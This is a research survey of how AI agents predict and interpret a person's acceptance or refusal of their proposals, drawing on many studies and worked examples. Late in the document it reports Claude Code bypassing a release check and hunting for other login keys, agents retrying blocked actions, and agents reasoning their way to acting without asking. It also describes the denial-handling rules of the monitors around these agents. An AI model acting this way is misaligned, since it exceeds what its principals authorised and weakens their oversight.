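chance of acceptance = t + (1 − t) × p

Here t is the share of proposals the principal accepts on trust, and p is the logistic model's estimate of the chance that she accepts a proposal she judges for herself. If t is 0.4, the predicted chance that she accepts the hotel room rises from 0.71 to 0.83. Even a principal who wants to stay with her friend would be predicted to accept it about 40 percent of the time.

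A single trust figure still can't capture a person who is alert at one moment and distracted at the next. In October 2026, Shekhar, Jeanpierre and Mouaddib (2026), in *From Proposal to Execution*, published a model in which the chance of acceptance, ρ, depends on the situation, the proposed action and how much attention the person is paying. A robot and a human have to choose between three bridges. The best one has an immediate cost and a large later reward, and the human looks less far ahead than the robot. If she accepts the robot's proposal to cross it, the result is worth 132. If she refuses, she takes a safe bridge worth 16.6. The robot could also cross the third bridge without asking, which is worth 120. Proposing the best bridge is therefore worth

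ρ × 132 + (1 − ρ) × 16.6

which is more than 120 only if ρ is above about 0.90. An attentive person who accepts 95 percent of the time brings the value to 126, and a distracted one who accepts 20 percent of the time brings it to 40. These figures value an acceptance with the robot's long foresight and a refusal with the human's short foresight, but using the long foresight for both would lower the threshold only to 0.89.

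In a simulated grid with three bridges, the human's attention also changed which advice was best. Just above the second bridge, the chance that the human would accept advice to cross rose from 0.47 at the lowest of five attention levels to 0.86 at the highest. At the three lowest levels, the robot did better by recommending a move left instead. A formula again simulated the human, so the results show only how much attention could matter with real people.

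### What people's answers show

How often programmers accept suggested code varies widely with what they are doing at the time. GitHub Copilot suggests code for a programmer to accept or reject as they type. *Reading Between the Lines* (2022) found that the chance of acceptance was 0.98 when programmers were putting off thinking about the suggestion, and 0.12 when they were thinking about new code to write. Programmers sometimes accept code just to read it with syntax highlighting, so the 0.98 is probably not a sign of good suggestions.

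Developers of coding assistants want to predict acceptance so they can hide suggestions programmers would reject. *Predicting Developer Acceptance of AI-Generated Code Suggestions* (2026) cites a study in which programmers rejected about 70 percent of Copilot's suggestions. *When to Show a Suggestion?* (2023) estimated from 168,000 suggestions shown to 535 programmers that selectively hiding suggestions would raise the acceptance rate by 7.2 percent.

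*Towards Automating Data Access Permissions in AI Agents* (Wu, Yang and colleagues, 2025) describes a model that predicts whether a user will let an agent share a piece of personal data, such as a passport number. In the study, 205 people made such decisions in imagined situations. The model combines a language model, which learns from each person's earlier decisions, with a second method that draws on the decisions of people with similar preferences. It predicted 85.1 percent of decisions correctly, and 94.4 percent when only high-confidence predictions were counted. With no record of the person's own decisions, accuracy was 66.9 percent. A record of just one to four earlier requests improved accuracy by 10.8 percent, so an agent can learn something useful about a new user from a few decisions.

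Accuracy can be a misleading measure of a model that predicts what people will accept. Users of Claude Code approve more than nine in ten of its permission prompts, so a model that always predicted "accept" would be right just as often but would never predict a refusal. It is more useful to check whether people accept about 70 percent of the proposals that the model gives a 70 percent chance of acceptance, and whether it gives lower chances to the proposals they refuse than to those they accept.

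The timing of a proposal matters as well as its content. *HALO* (2026) evaluated ten models that offer help without being asked. Of 3,575 rejected responses, 61 percent came too early or went further than the situation called for. An agent could be refused for either reason even if its goal was right. In *Proactive Agent Research Environment* (2026), simulated users could accept a proposal, reject it or look for more information first. If an assistant based a proposal on an email the user hadn't read, the user had to check the email before deciding. Waiting until the user had read it would have given the proposal a better chance of immediate acceptance.

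Simulated users can answer many questions at little cost, but an acceptance model trained on their answers would probably predict too few refusals. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared 31 simulators built on language models with 451 people doing the same 165 tasks. The simulators were more cooperative, objected less often when something went wrong, and often rated the agent more favourably. *On Evaluating User Simulators for Interactive Agents* (2026) warns that a simulated user may sound natural while approving broken work, so a developer can't rule out the problem just by reading the conversations.

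### Goals missing from the list

The five steps work only if the list includes the person's actual goal. If the agent never thinks of the friend across town, and divides that goal's probability between the other two in proportion to their own probabilities, it predicts an acceptance probability of 0.89 instead of 0.71, an error that more careful arithmetic can't correct.

People leave some goals unstated because they think any plan the agent chooses will achieve them. *Inferring Implicit Goals Across Differing Task Models* (Tulli, Vasileiou and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a tourist who asks for a route to an art museum. She doesn't know that the city has a metro, so she expects to cross the river and walk through the centre. She may be looking forward to both, but she sees no need to say so. The agent then sends her by metro, and she misses both.

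Tulli and colleagues treat *bottlenecks*, places that every route to the destination passes through, as candidates for these unstated goals. The agent starts with a set of possible versions of the tourist's picture of the city and finds the bottlenecks in each. If one route can include all of them, the agent takes it without asking her anything. Otherwise, it asks her yes-or-no questions about individual candidates, in an order that minimises the expected number of questions.

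The agent should first ask about candidates that no route can include. If the bridge is closed, for example, it should ask whether the person wanted to cross the river. If she says yes, the agent knows that no plan can give her everything she wants. If she says no, it has ruled out an obstacle that it would have had to ask about eventually.

In simulated mazes on a 4×4 grid, this method needed 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, compared with 3.7 to 4.8 for asking about every candidate. On an 8×8 grid, it needed about 3 questions instead of 12 in three of the four environments. Software answered the questions, always correctly. The method treats any question as worse than any detour, so it could take the tourist past sights she doesn't care about to avoid asking her. It also finds only goals that she thinks are inevitable, so a wish to spend the morning at home would not appear among the bottlenecks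 of a journey to a conference.

Some tasks have far too many possible goals to list. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) trained an assistant to help people build houses in the video game Minecraft. Only the person can see a plan of the house. The building grid has 11 × 10 × 10 locations and there are ten types of block, counting empty space, so there are more than 10^400 possible houses.

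From what the person builds, a neural network estimates how likely each type of block is to belong at each location, rather than how likely each possible house is. The network also predicts the person's next actions, and a search procedure uses both predictions to compare possible sequences of moves. The assistant gains 1 point for a correct block and loses 1 for a wrong one. If it looks only one move ahead, it should therefore place a block when it is more than 50 percent sure the block is correct.

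Separating prediction from action helped AssistanceZero build 27 percent of the house, compared with at most about 7 percent for a standard learning method that had to learn both at once. Most of the standard method's blocks were wrong early in training, so it learned to do very little. AssistanceZero also reduced the number of blocks that a simulated human had to place or break from 200 to 158.

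Laidlaw and colleagues also tested ways of predicting what people do, using recordings of five people over 18 building sessions. Models that assumed people choose nearly the best action predicted their moves poorly and built much faster than they did. One of these models approximated the kind of noisy rationality that the logistic formula assumes. Models that imitated the recordings predicted individual moves best but built too slowly. A combination of imitation and planning matched people most closely overall, completing 75 percent of a house in ten minutes, compared with 80 percent for people. Answering yes or no is much simpler than building a house, so the logistic formula may predict those answers better, but a developer should check it against real ones.

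The assistant also helped people it had not trained with. Participants rated its helpfulness at 3.1 out of 5 on average, compared with 1.7 for an assistant trained to imitate a human helper and 4.0 for an expert human. If a participant broke a block that the assistant had placed too high, the assistant often removed the other misplaced blocks. Learning from such corrections suits a game in which anyone can undo a wrong block with one move, but it wouldn't suit booking a non-refundable room.

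Language models can suggest possible goals for almost any task, but they often miss the ones a person actually has. Sikes and Sreedharan tested this in *Do You Even Know What I Want?* (2026), using planning problems from five domains. Each model received some of a person's goals, the plan she expected the agent to follow, and her partly mistaken beliefs about the starting situation. It then had to name the goals she had left out.

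Two models finished most of the problems in every domain. Qwen3.5-27B had the best score, finding all the withheld goals in 56 percent of problems in a domain about planetary rovers. Gemma-4-26B had the worst, in a domain about satellites, finding them all in 8 percent of problems with one wording of the instructions and 3 percent with another. These are mid-sized open models, so the strongest current models might do considerably better. But the problems came with complete formal descriptions of the task, which a booking agent never gets.

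None of the models asked questions unless instructed to. When Sikes and Sreedharan had them ask, with another language model answering for the person, Gemma's score on block-stacking problems rose from 18 to 55 percent, but Qwen's score on the rover problems fell from 56 to 52 percent. Some of the answers simply listed the missing goals, and others were wrong. Asking can also add false goals to the agent's list. After receiving answers, Qwen added goals that the person didn't have in 36 percent of cases, compared with 11 percent before.

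### Acceptance and benefit

Even a perfect prediction of her answer wouldn't tell the agent what to propose. In the Off-Switch Game, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues value a request by multiplying the chance of acceptance by the value of the action in each possible case, and then averaging. The difference shows up when the agent compares the non-refundable room with a dull but refundable one further out, worth +1 to her whatever she wants:

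| Proposal | Predicted acceptance | Average value of proposing it |
|---|---|---|
| Non-refundable room | 0.71 | 2.18 |
| Refundable room | 0.73 | 0.73 |
| Non-refundable room, trust of 0.4 | 0.83 | 1.75 |

An agent that optimized for her approval would propose the refundable room, and she would lose two thirds of the benefit. The last row shows that trust can raise acceptance while lowering the benefit, because she approves more of the bookings that are bad for her.

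Bhat and colleagues found something similar with real people. They had 24 students search 40 simulated sites for threats. At each site, a robot recommended whether to send in an armoured vehicle first. Sending it was safer but took about 15 seconds. One version of the robot learned how each student weighed safety against time and adopted the same weights. Students followed 35.6 of its 40 recommendations on average, compared with 28.2 for a version that did not learn. They also trusted it more and reported less effort. But their performance, measured by their own stated priorities, did not improve significantly. Bhat and colleagues suggest that students already had enough information to decide for themselves, so the robot mostly learned to recommend what they would have done anyway. But a study of 24 people could easily miss a modest improvement.

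Choosing proposals by their acceptance rate can also favour less useful help. *When to Show a Suggestion?* reports that using acceptance as a reward could favour fragments of code over complete segments. A programmer may well accept a fragment more readily because it is quick to check, even if the complete segment would save her more work. Training an agent on approval gives it the same preference.

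Grand-Clément and Pauphilet (2022), in *The Best Decisions Are Not the Best Advice*, propose choosing recommendations by the result the person and the algorithm achieve together. In their model, the person follows each recommendation with probability θ and otherwise does what she usually does. They prove that if the algorithm assumes she will follow its plan exactly, even rare departures can make the result arbitrarily bad.

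Suppose an agent finds a cheap night flight to a remote airport, where a coach will be waiting. The plan is worth 100 to the person if she takes the coach. If she looks for a taxi instead, as she usually does, she will be stranded, which is worth −1,000. Without advice she would book a direct flight worth 60. If she follows each recommendation 95 percent of the time, then once she has booked the night flight, its expected value is 0.95 × 100 − 0.05 × 1,000 = 45. This is less than 60, so the agent should recommend the direct flight, even though she would probably accept the night flight.

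## What should an agent conclude from a rejection?

Suppose the principal refuses the non-refundable room beside the conference centre. The agent's acceptance model had put the chance that she would accept at 71 percent, so the agent should revise some of its estimates. She may be staying with her friend across town. But if the request reached her in the middle of a meeting and she refused just to dismiss it, the agent has learned almost nothing about where she wants to stay.

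### What can cause a rejection

The principal may have a different goal than the agent assumed, or know a fact the agent missed. She may distrust the agent, or the proposal may have come at a bad time. She may also worry about how accepting it would look to someone else.

In *DRACULA* (Balepur, Hamada et al., 2026), 19 computer science researchers used an agent over five weeks to write reports on scientific papers. Before writing each report, the agent proposed actions, such as adding a section on datasets, and the researchers explained why they did or didn't want each one. They rejected about 2,900 of 8,103 proposals, most often because the action narrowed the report too much (397 cases), concerned an irrelevant topic (326) or missed what the researcher was trying to do (294). They cited a limitation of the system in only 19 cases.

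Most of these refusals were therefore about goals. But the researchers were paid to consider every proposal, and they ticked boxes on a list with nothing at stake, so distrust and bad timing had little chance to cause refusals.

When the agent has missed a fact, the person may still want what it was trying to achieve. *SWE-chat* (2026), a collection of real sessions with coding agents, separates corrections from outright rejections. In one rejection, the user undid the agent's finished work and asked for a completely different approach. The user in one correction pointed out a data field the agent had overlooked but kept the original goal. After a correction like that, the agent should update its beliefs about the software but not its estimate of the goal.

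An agent can easily mistake a rejection caused by bad timing for a lasting preference. *A Life of Its Own* (2026) examines AI companions and assistants that contact people unprompted. In an assistant called Leon, a language model classifies a reply as a refusal or not, and a refusal becomes a lasting rule. The model could turn "maybe later" into a permanent ban, or fail to treat it as a refusal. In a companion app called Miru, a refusal becomes part of a record of the relationship. The researchers found no code that shows this record to the user, so the user can't correct a misreading.

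Concern for reputation can make people refuse advice they know is better than their own judgement. Weitzner (2024), in *Reputational Algorithm Aversion*, models a worker who makes a forecast after seeing an algorithm's. Half the workers are more accurate than the algorithm, the rest are less accurate, and each worker knows which kind they are. The worker wants to look skilled to a manager, who sees both forecasts and the outcome. If only skilled workers overrode the algorithm, an override would prove skill, and everyone would want to override it. In equilibrium, less skilled workers therefore sometimes override it.

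For example, suppose skilled workers are right 90 percent of the time, the algorithm 80 percent and less skilled workers 60 percent. When less skilled workers disagree with the algorithm, they are right only 27 percent of the time. Yet in the model's solution with these invented figures, they still override it in about 55 percent of disagreements. Just under half of all overrides are then correct, compared with 69 percent if only skilled workers overrode the algorithm. An agent should therefore learn less from a refusal when it assists an employee whose manager is watching than when it books a private holiday.

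### Updating the three goals

Bayes' rule shows how far a refusal should shift the agent's beliefs:

P(goal | refusal) = P(goal) × P(refusal | goal) / P(refusal)

For the non-refundable room, the chance of refusal under each goal is 1 minus the chance of acceptance that the agent has already calculated.

| What she wants | Prior | Chance she refuses | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
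| To walk to the sessions | 0.5 | 0.018 | 0.009 | 0.03 |
| To keep the cost down | 0.3 | 0.269 | 0.081 | 0.28 |
| To stay with a friend across town | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.200 | 0.69 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.289 | 1 |

The friend was the least likely of the three goals before the refusal, and is now much the most likely.

This calculation assumes that she refused because of what the room was worth to her. Suppose instead there is a 0.3 chance that she would refuse any proposal for an unrelated reason, such as being busy. Her chance of refusing under each goal is then 0.3 plus 0.7 times the figure in the table:

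| What she wants | Prior | Chance she refuses | Prior × chance | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| To walk to the sessions | 0.5 | 0.313 | 0.156 | 0.31 |
| To keep the cost down | 0.3 | 0.488 | 0.146 | 0.29 |
| To stay with a friend across town | 0.2 | 0.998 | 0.200 | 0.40 |
| Total | 1 | | 0.502 | 1 |

The probability of the friend now rises only to 0.40. This agent should expect the unrelated reason to be present in about 60 percent of refusals (0.3 out of 0.502), so it learns less about her goal from each one.

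The agent's next proposal depends on which calculation it used. Say it can propose the same room again, the refundable room further out, or a tram pass. The pass is worth +3 to her if she is staying across town and −2 otherwise. The table gives the average value of making each proposal, counting the chance that she refuses:

| Next proposal | Agent ignores unrelated reasons | Agent allows for a reason that has now passed | Agent allows for a reason that lasts |
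|---|---|---|---|
| The same room | 0.32 | 1.43 | 0.13 |
| The refundable room | 0.73 | 0.73 | 0.29 |
| The tram pass | 1.90 | 0.99 | 0.76 |

An agent that ignores reasons for refusal unrelated to the room proposes the tram pass. An agent that thinks she may just have been busy should offer the same room again at a better moment. But if the unrelated reason is likely to last, as distrust would, a second offer is nearly worthless. If she distrusts the agent, she would refuse again, and if she doesn't, her first refusal probably meant that she didn't want the room. So the agent should propose the pass, even though it gives the friend the same 0.40 probability as before.

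The agent's conclusion depends heavily on the figure of 0.3. The agent could estimate this figure from how often she refuses things she plainly wanted, such as bookings she had requested herself, but asking her why she refused would be quicker.

### Learning too much from one refusal

Three studies based on a board game, Gnomes at Night, show what can happen when a player treats one refusal as conclusive. In the game, two players share one token in a maze and try to reach a treasure. Each sees a different set of walls and can move the token only where their own side has no wall. When a wall blocks one player, the other may be able to move the token past it.

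In *Human-Agent Cooperation in Games under Incomplete Information through Natural Language Communication*, Chen, Fried and Topcu (2024) built an agent that plays this game with a person, taking turns on a 9×9 grid. The agent starts by assuming that the person can move in any direction from any square, then requests moves in plain English. If the person rejects a request to move right, the agent records that the person can't move right from that square and never plans on that move again.

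In the experiment, 150 people played five rounds with another person, with this agent, or with a version that couldn't send or receive messages. In four of the five rounds, people reached the treasure in fewer turns with the communicating agent than with the silent one. Pairs of people were more efficient than pairs with either agent.

By the end of the games, the agent had worked out the general layout of the person's walls, but it had also recorded walls that didn't exist. The researchers suggest that human error or misread messages may have caused this. In a separate test, the language model that interpreted the messages identified the player's intention correctly only 74 percent of the time. Hidden goals may also have contributed. In three of the rounds only the person could see the treasure, so they might reject a move to the right because the treasure was on the left, and the agent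 would record a wall.

An agent that wrongly infers a wall from a rejection tends to keep believing in it, because it never proposes the move again and so gives the person no chance to accept it. An agent that concluded from one refusal that the person it works for dislikes hotels near conference centres would have the same problem.

Chen, Zhu and colleagues (2024), in *Learning to Coordinate without Communication under Incomplete Information*, measured the error in simulations. One software player, the seeker, knew where the treasure was, and the other, the helper, did not. Whenever the helper made a different move from the one the seeker wanted, the seeker assumed that a wall had blocked the move it wanted and stored the wall permanently, even though the helper may just not have understood.

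| | Walls remembered, 9×9 maze | Share wrong | Walls remembered, 12×12 maze | Share wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helper guesses what the seeker wants | 23.3 | 32% | 40.4 | 44% |
| Helper infers it from the seeker's moves | 11.8 | 14% | 12.2 | 17% |

The seeker used the same rule in every case, and that rule ignored misunderstandings as a cause of rejection. It made fewer mistakes with the better helper because misunderstandings were rarer.

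Another remedy is to change the rule. In Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Human-Agent Coordination in Games under Incomplete Information via Multi-Step Intent*, the agent keeps a probability for each possible move instead of a list of walls. It goes by what its partner does, because what people say can be mistaken or misread. For each move it keeps two counts, α and β, which both start at 1, and it estimates the probability that the move is possible as

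α / (α + β)

When the partner makes the move, α goes up. When the partner leaves the same square in another direction, β goes up by a smaller amount, because a player can have many reasons for not trying a move. With made-up increases of 2 for α and 0.5 for β, the estimate falls from 0.50 to 0.29 after the partner passes up the move three times. If the partner then makes the move once, the estimate rises to 0.55, a correction that a permanent list of walls wouldn't allow.

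In the accompanying experiment, 18 students each played with three agents. The experiment compared ways of planning, and all three agents used this form of memory, so the results don't show how much the memory helped. The agent that considered the whole path a student had marked succeeded in three more games out of 54 (5.56 percentage points) than one that considered only the next step. Students became frustrated when an agent seemed to ignore the path they wanted, which is a drawback of giving too little weight to what people say.

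### Learning nothing and repeating the request

An agent can also learn too little from a rejection. If unrelated reasons for refusing arise independently each time, a second refusal of the non-refundable room raises the probability of the friend from 0.40 to 0.62. Proposing the tram pass is then worth more than twice as much as proposing the room a third time (1.69 against 0.75). It was reasonable to repeat the room proposal once at a better time, but a third attempt would not be reasonable by the agent's own figures.

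Current agents often repeat a rejected action. *LEANGUARD* (2026) tests software that blocks an agent's action when it breaks a rule, such as acting without a required confirmation. When the software denied actions without saying what was missing, one small model made 271 blocked attempts at 141 different actions, or about 1.9 per action. When the denial included the missing requirement, the model made 1.4 blocked attempts per action.

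Across five models, telling agents why an action was denied reduced blocked attempts from 983 to 719. The share of denied actions that agents later carried out properly rose from 5.5 to 9.1 percent. The share of tasks completed rose from 68.9 to 70.9 percent, which could be due to chance. Agents given reasons were less repetitive, but they still seldom carried out a denied action properly, partly because an agent can't always meet the missing requirement.

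Repeating an unchanged request to a software rule is pointless because the rule will give the same answer every time, but a person's answer can change with her circumstances. Balepur and colleagues found that the researchers disagreed with some of their own earlier choices when their goals had changed. An agent should therefore give an old refusal less weight than a recent one, though this doesn't entitle it to keep asking until the person gives in.

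### Ceasing to ask

Refusals can also lead an agent to act without asking. Before any refusal, booking the non-refundable room without asking was worth 1.1 on average, compared with 2.18 for proposing it. If the principal refuses everything with probability *u* for unrelated reasons, proposing the room is worth 2.18 × (1 − *u*). If the agent estimates that *u* is above about one half, it will calculate that booking without asking is worth more.

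An agent that blames refusals on the person's mood or inattention can therefore justify not asking. It would be most likely to do this with someone who often refuses because she distrusts it, and she would have the most reason to object.

*Trust-Aware Assistance Seeking in Human-Supervised Autonomy* (Mangalindan, Rovira and Srivastava, 2024) studies a robot that responds to distrust by asking for help more often. In the simulation, the robot collects objects from grocery shelves while a person watches. For each object, it either tries to collect it or asks the person to take over by remote control. The person can interrupt an attempt, which amounts to a rejection. A successful attempt scores 3, a failed one −4, an interrupted one 0 and a request for help 1.

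In the first experiment, the robot succeeded in 97 percent of its attempts at easy objects and 75 percent at hard ones, where obstacles stood in the way. Using data from 33 students, the researchers fitted a model in which each person's trust is either high or low at any moment. People almost never interrupted the robot on easy objects. On hard ones, they let it proceed 94 percent of the time when their trust was high and 43 percent when it was low.

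An interruption on a hard object is therefore strong evidence of distrust. In the model, a person has an 82 percent chance of starting with high trust. By Bayes' rule, one interruption would lower that to about 32 percent. The interruption is much weaker evidence about whether the robot would have failed, since the robot's chance of success was the same whether or not the person trusted it.

If nobody interrupts, an attempt at a hard object is worth 0.75 × 3 − 0.25 × 4 = 1.25 on average. With interruptions, the average falls to 1.18 when trust is high and 0.54 when trust is low. Asking for help is always worth 1. A robot that averages over everyone values an attempt at 1.02, slightly more than asking, so it never asks. The trust-aware robot asks for help with hard objects unless it puts the probability of high trust above 0.73.

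In a second experiment, 18 other people worked with both robots. The median score was 84 with the trust-aware robot and 69 with the one that never asked. People also reported more trust in the trust-aware robot afterwards.

It is less clear that asking for help builds trust. The estimated probability that a request on a hard object changes trust from low to high is 0.13, with a margin of error of 0.17. The threshold of 0.73 is also almost exactly the break-even point for the scores on a single object, so the robot would follow much the same policy if its requests had no effect on trust. Its advantage may come mainly from handing over the objects on which people would have interrupted it. That is useful in itself, but the robot is then asking a person to do a job, not to approve a proposal.

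An agent can also make the opposite mistake and stop offering help altogether. *KnowU-Bench* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) tested agents on a simulated phone whose user had given no instruction. The agent had to act, ask or stay silent, and it failed if it took a prohibited action after the user had refused. In these tasks, 80 percent of Claude Sonnet 4.6's failures came from intervening or staying passive when it shouldn't have.

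### Reaching the same end by another route

If the principal refuses the non-refundable room and the agent books the same room through another website, it has obeyed her refusal only in the narrowest sense. Whether she would accept a less similar alternative depends on why she refused. A refundable booking in the same hotel would suit her if she disliked the terms, but not if she is staying with her friend. An agent that doesn't know the reason should propose the alternative instead of booking it.

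Software agents run into this problem when they try to work around an obstacle. In one case Anthropic describes, a check stopped Claude Code from releasing some software, and the agent tried again with an option that skipped the check. In another, the agent couldn't log in to a service and began searching the computer for other login keys. Both actions served the user's task, but the user hadn't authorised either.

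When Claude Code's automated check blocks an action, it returns the reason to the agent with an instruction to respect the boundary in good faith. The agent should look for a safer path and not try to get around the block. After three denials in a row, or twenty in a session, the system hands the decision back to the person.

A single denial is often wrong. If one action in a thousand were dangerous, the check, at the earlier version's error rates (0.4 percent false alarms and 17 percent misses), would correctly block about 8 actions in 10,000 and wrongly block about 40. The agent should obey anyway, because it can't reliably tell which denials are mistaken, and finding another way to do the task usually takes little effort.

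Three denials in a row are much stronger evidence than one of a problem that needs a person. If false alarms were independent, the chance that three given harmless actions in a row would all trigger one would be about 1 in 16 million. In practice, false alarms have shared causes. According to Anthropic's current documentation, repeated blocks usually mean that the check lacks information about the user's systems, which the user can supply. But a session with 5,000 harmless actions would, on average, reach the limit of twenty through scattered false alarms alone.

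The original design ended a session that nobody was watching when it reached either limit, but now the action stays blocked and Claude carries on with other work. The reason Claude receives is often just the name of a rule, such as "Data Exfiltration", which is probably less useful than the specific requirements in *LEANGUARD*.

OpenAI's *Auto-review* sets similar rules for its coding agent, Codex. After a denial, Codex must not pursue the same outcome by a workaround. It may continue only with a substantially safer alternative; otherwise it must stop and ask the user. The system interrupts Codex after three denials in a row or ten in the last fifty reviews. It reports review timeouts separately, with a note that a timeout alone doesn't show the action was unsafe. OpenAI reports that in its own use, Codex found an acceptable solution after more than half of denials.

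In Claude Code, a user's refusal normally lasts longer than an approval. If a user writes "don't push", meaning that the agent must not upload its changes, a check on the agent's actions blocks uploads until the user lifts the ban, even if the agent decides that the user's conditions have been met. An approval normally covers one action. This difference makes sense because applying an approval too broadly can destroy files, while applying a refusal too broadly usually only leads to an extra request. But the check finds the ban by rereading the conversation each time, so the ban can be lost if the software shortens a long conversation and drops that message. Anthropic therefore advises users who need a guarantee to set a permanent rule.

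## Can communication close the gap?

An agent that has to guess why its principal refused will often guess wrong. Instead, the two could share what they know before the principal answers. In the File Deletion Game, a one-word label is enough, but there the agent already knows which fact matters, sending the message takes no effort, and the message is always understood. In most real decisions, the principal or the agent has to work out what to say or ask, and whether it is worth the effort.

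### Asking for reasons before answering

Chu-Carroll and Carberry tackled this problem in the 1990s in *Generating Information-Sharing Subdialogues in Expert-User Consultation*. In one of their examples, a travel agent and a customer arranging a trip for two other people are discussing a USAir flight when the travel agent suggests American Airlines instead. The customer asks why. The travel agent explains that the travellers might not get seats together on USAir because of problems with its seat maps, whereas American usually grants whatever the agency requests. The customer replies that she doesn't know whether they care about sitting together, and stays with USAir.

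The customer had no reason to switch when she first heard the proposal. Chu-Carroll and Carberry argue that a collaborator in her position shouldn't refuse yet, because the other side may know something that supports the proposal. She also shouldn't accept just because she knows of no objection. For example, if a student tells an adviser that next term's AI course has been cancelled, without saying where the news came from, the adviser should ask, even without evidence against the claim.

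Their procedure, which they wrote for a computer that evaluates a person's proposals, has three steps:

1. Check each reason for the proposal, both whether it is true and whether it really supports the proposal. Accept it, reject it or mark it as uncertain.
2. Judge the proposal twice, once as if every uncertain reason held and once as if none did.
3. If both judgements are "accept" or both are "reject", give that answer. Otherwise, exchange information and judge again.

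After hearing the travel agent's reasons, the customer believes that American would seat the travellers together, but she isn't sure that this is a reason to switch. American is better if the travellers care about sitting together, but otherwise USAir is fine. Because the answer would change her choice, the procedure would have her find out, perhaps by phoning them. In the actual conversation, she discounts the reason. Now suppose American cost $300 more and she would never pay that for adjacent seats. She would refuse whether or not the travellers cared about sitting together, so phoning would be a waste of time.

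If several reasons are uncertain, the program looks for the smallest set that would settle the question, starting with those it is closest to accepting. Sets matter because some facts are useful only in combination. Suppose a train would be worth 10 more to a principal than her flight if a strike is over and her air ticket is refundable, and 20 less otherwise. Each condition independently has even odds of being true. Learning only one of these facts would never make her switch, because even if it favored the train, the train would still be worth 5 less than the flight on average. Learning both is worth 2.5 on average. The method of Dong and colleagues values one question at a time, so it would ask neither.

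Chu-Carroll and Carberry also match the way of raising a doubt to what the doubter knows:

| What she has | What she does |
|---|---|
| One piece of evidence that alone stops her accepting | Mentions it and invites a correction |
| No evidence against the proposal, and no idea of the reasons for it | Asks why |
| Weaker evidence against it, and no idea of the reasons for it | Asks why and mentions her evidence |
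| Weaker evidence against it, and knowledge of the reasons for it | Says she is unsure and explains her doubts |

In another of their examples, a student wants to take logic because Dr. Smith is teaching it, and the adviser asks whether Dr. Smith isn't going on sabbatical. The student could reply that Dr. Smith has postponed the sabbatical or will teach the course anyway. Naming the obstacle lets the other side correct either the fact or the conclusion drawn from it. Similarly, if a principal answers the six o'clock proposal with "but there's a flight at eight" instead of just refusing, the agent has a chance to tell her that the airline has cancelled the later flight.

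The procedure keeps exchanges short, but it starts one whenever the two judgements differ, however little is at stake.

### Agents that can ask, tell, both or neither

*Communication and Verification in LLM Agents towards Collaboration under Information Asymmetry* (Peng, Ma and colleagues, 2025) measures how much asking questions and sharing clues each contribute. Two language-model agents have to sort objects into four bins. Each agent has some of the clues, such as that two objects belong in the same row, and can reach only its own side of the table and the middle. Placing an object, asking a question and sharing a clue each take one move.

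The researchers trained small open models for the game and varied what they could do. These results are for Llama 3.1 8B, with added software that filtered out moves that broke the rules or contradicted known clues:

| What both agents can do | Puzzles solved | Moves, compared with the shortest solution |
|---|---|---|
| Ask and tell | 89% | 1.52 times |
| Ask, and tell only when asked | 83% | 1.25 times |
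| Tell only | 65% | 1.52 times |
| Neither | 54% | 1.82 times |
| Neither, without step-by-step reasoning | 94% | 1.68 times |

Among the agents that reasoned step by step, those that could both ask and tell solved the most puzzles, and asking helped more than telling. An agent that volunteers a clue has to guess what its partner lacks, which a question would reveal. Without the filter, 79 percent of the clues that tell-only agents shared were redundant, compared with 60 percent for agents that could do both and less than 1 percent for agents that shared only when asked.

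However, silent agents that didn't reason step by step and relied on trial and error scored highest. The game favors this approach because a guess between two bins fails half the time, which adds half a move on average, while a question and its answer take two moves, though the answer may also help to place other objects. Guessing between two non-refundable flights would be far more expensive.

Partners with different abilities generally did worse. An agent that could ask and tell solved 79 percent of puzzles with a silent partner and 67 percent with a tell-only partner. The worst pairing, at 41 percent, put a tell-only agent with one that could share only when asked. The tell-only agent couldn't ask for its partner's clues, so it never got them. An approval prompt with two buttons creates a similar mismatch, because the agent can tell the principal what it knows but she can't tell it about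 the flight at eight.

Peng and colleagues then had 30 people play 12 games each with four versions of the agent. People solved 92 percent of the puzzles with the agent that could ask and tell, 91 percent with the silent one, 88 percent with the one that told only when asked, and 78 percent with the tell-only one. Games took about 19 moves with both the ask-and-tell agent and the silent one. The silent agent made 3.6 failed placements per game, while the ask-and-tell agent made 1.9 and used about 1.9 moves on messages. Each message therefore replaced roughly one failed placement, so talking would save effort wherever a mistake takes more effort than a message.

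Participants found the silent agent the most confusing, though the evidence is modest (p = 0.045). They also tried to talk to it about three times per game, as often as they did with the agent that answered.

### When talking is the hard part

Current models can lose a great deal just by having to put things into words. VanderHoeven, Nath and Krishnaswamy (2026) tested this in *Flout at Your Own Risk* with a construction task. Three directors each see one side of a block structure and give instructions to a builder, the only one who can move blocks. The structures started about 30 percent complete on average.

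A single agent that could see every side raised this to 92 or 93 percent in 20 turns, depending on the model. Teams that had to work by giving and following instructions reached only 40 to 46 percent, even when every member could see every side. When the views were split between the directors, teams typically gained 6 to 8 percentage points, compared with 10 to 16 when everyone could see every side. Most of the loss therefore occurred even without private information. The single agent also received three suggested moves each turn, which probably accounts for some of its lead. The models tested were small.

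VanderHoeven and colleagues sorted the faulty messages using the philosopher Paul Grice's rules of conversation, under which speakers should be truthful, relevant, suitably brief and clear. Inaccurate messages did the most harm, followed in order by irrelevant, overlong and ambiguous ones. A good listener can often find the right move in a rambling message, but not in a false one. For example, some directors kept giving instructions after their own side was complete, and builders that followed them made more failed moves. A stronger builder coped better with long messages but not with irrelevant ones. An agent that writes approval requests should therefore put accuracy before style.

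Talking also takes time. In *GPTNT*, Parekh, McCallum and colleagues (2026) used the video game *Keep Talking and Nobody Explodes*, in which one player sees a bomb and the other has the manual for defusing it. When each of five models, including GPT-5.2 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, played in real time with a copy of itself, none defused any of ten bombs. Ten pairs of people defused an average of 2.8 bombs out of ten, but they could speak aloud, while the models had to write.

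When Parekh and colleagues then stopped the clock while the models were generating text, the models defused 2 bombs in 50 attempts. On simpler, single-puzzle bombs, stopping the clock raised the success rate from 9.5 to 24.4 percent. Time pressure was therefore only part of the problem. The models also lost track of what had happened and rarely recovered from mistakes. The researchers had turned off extended reasoning to save time, so these models might do better at a slower task, and newer models might do better at this one.

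### Showing a person the agent's guess

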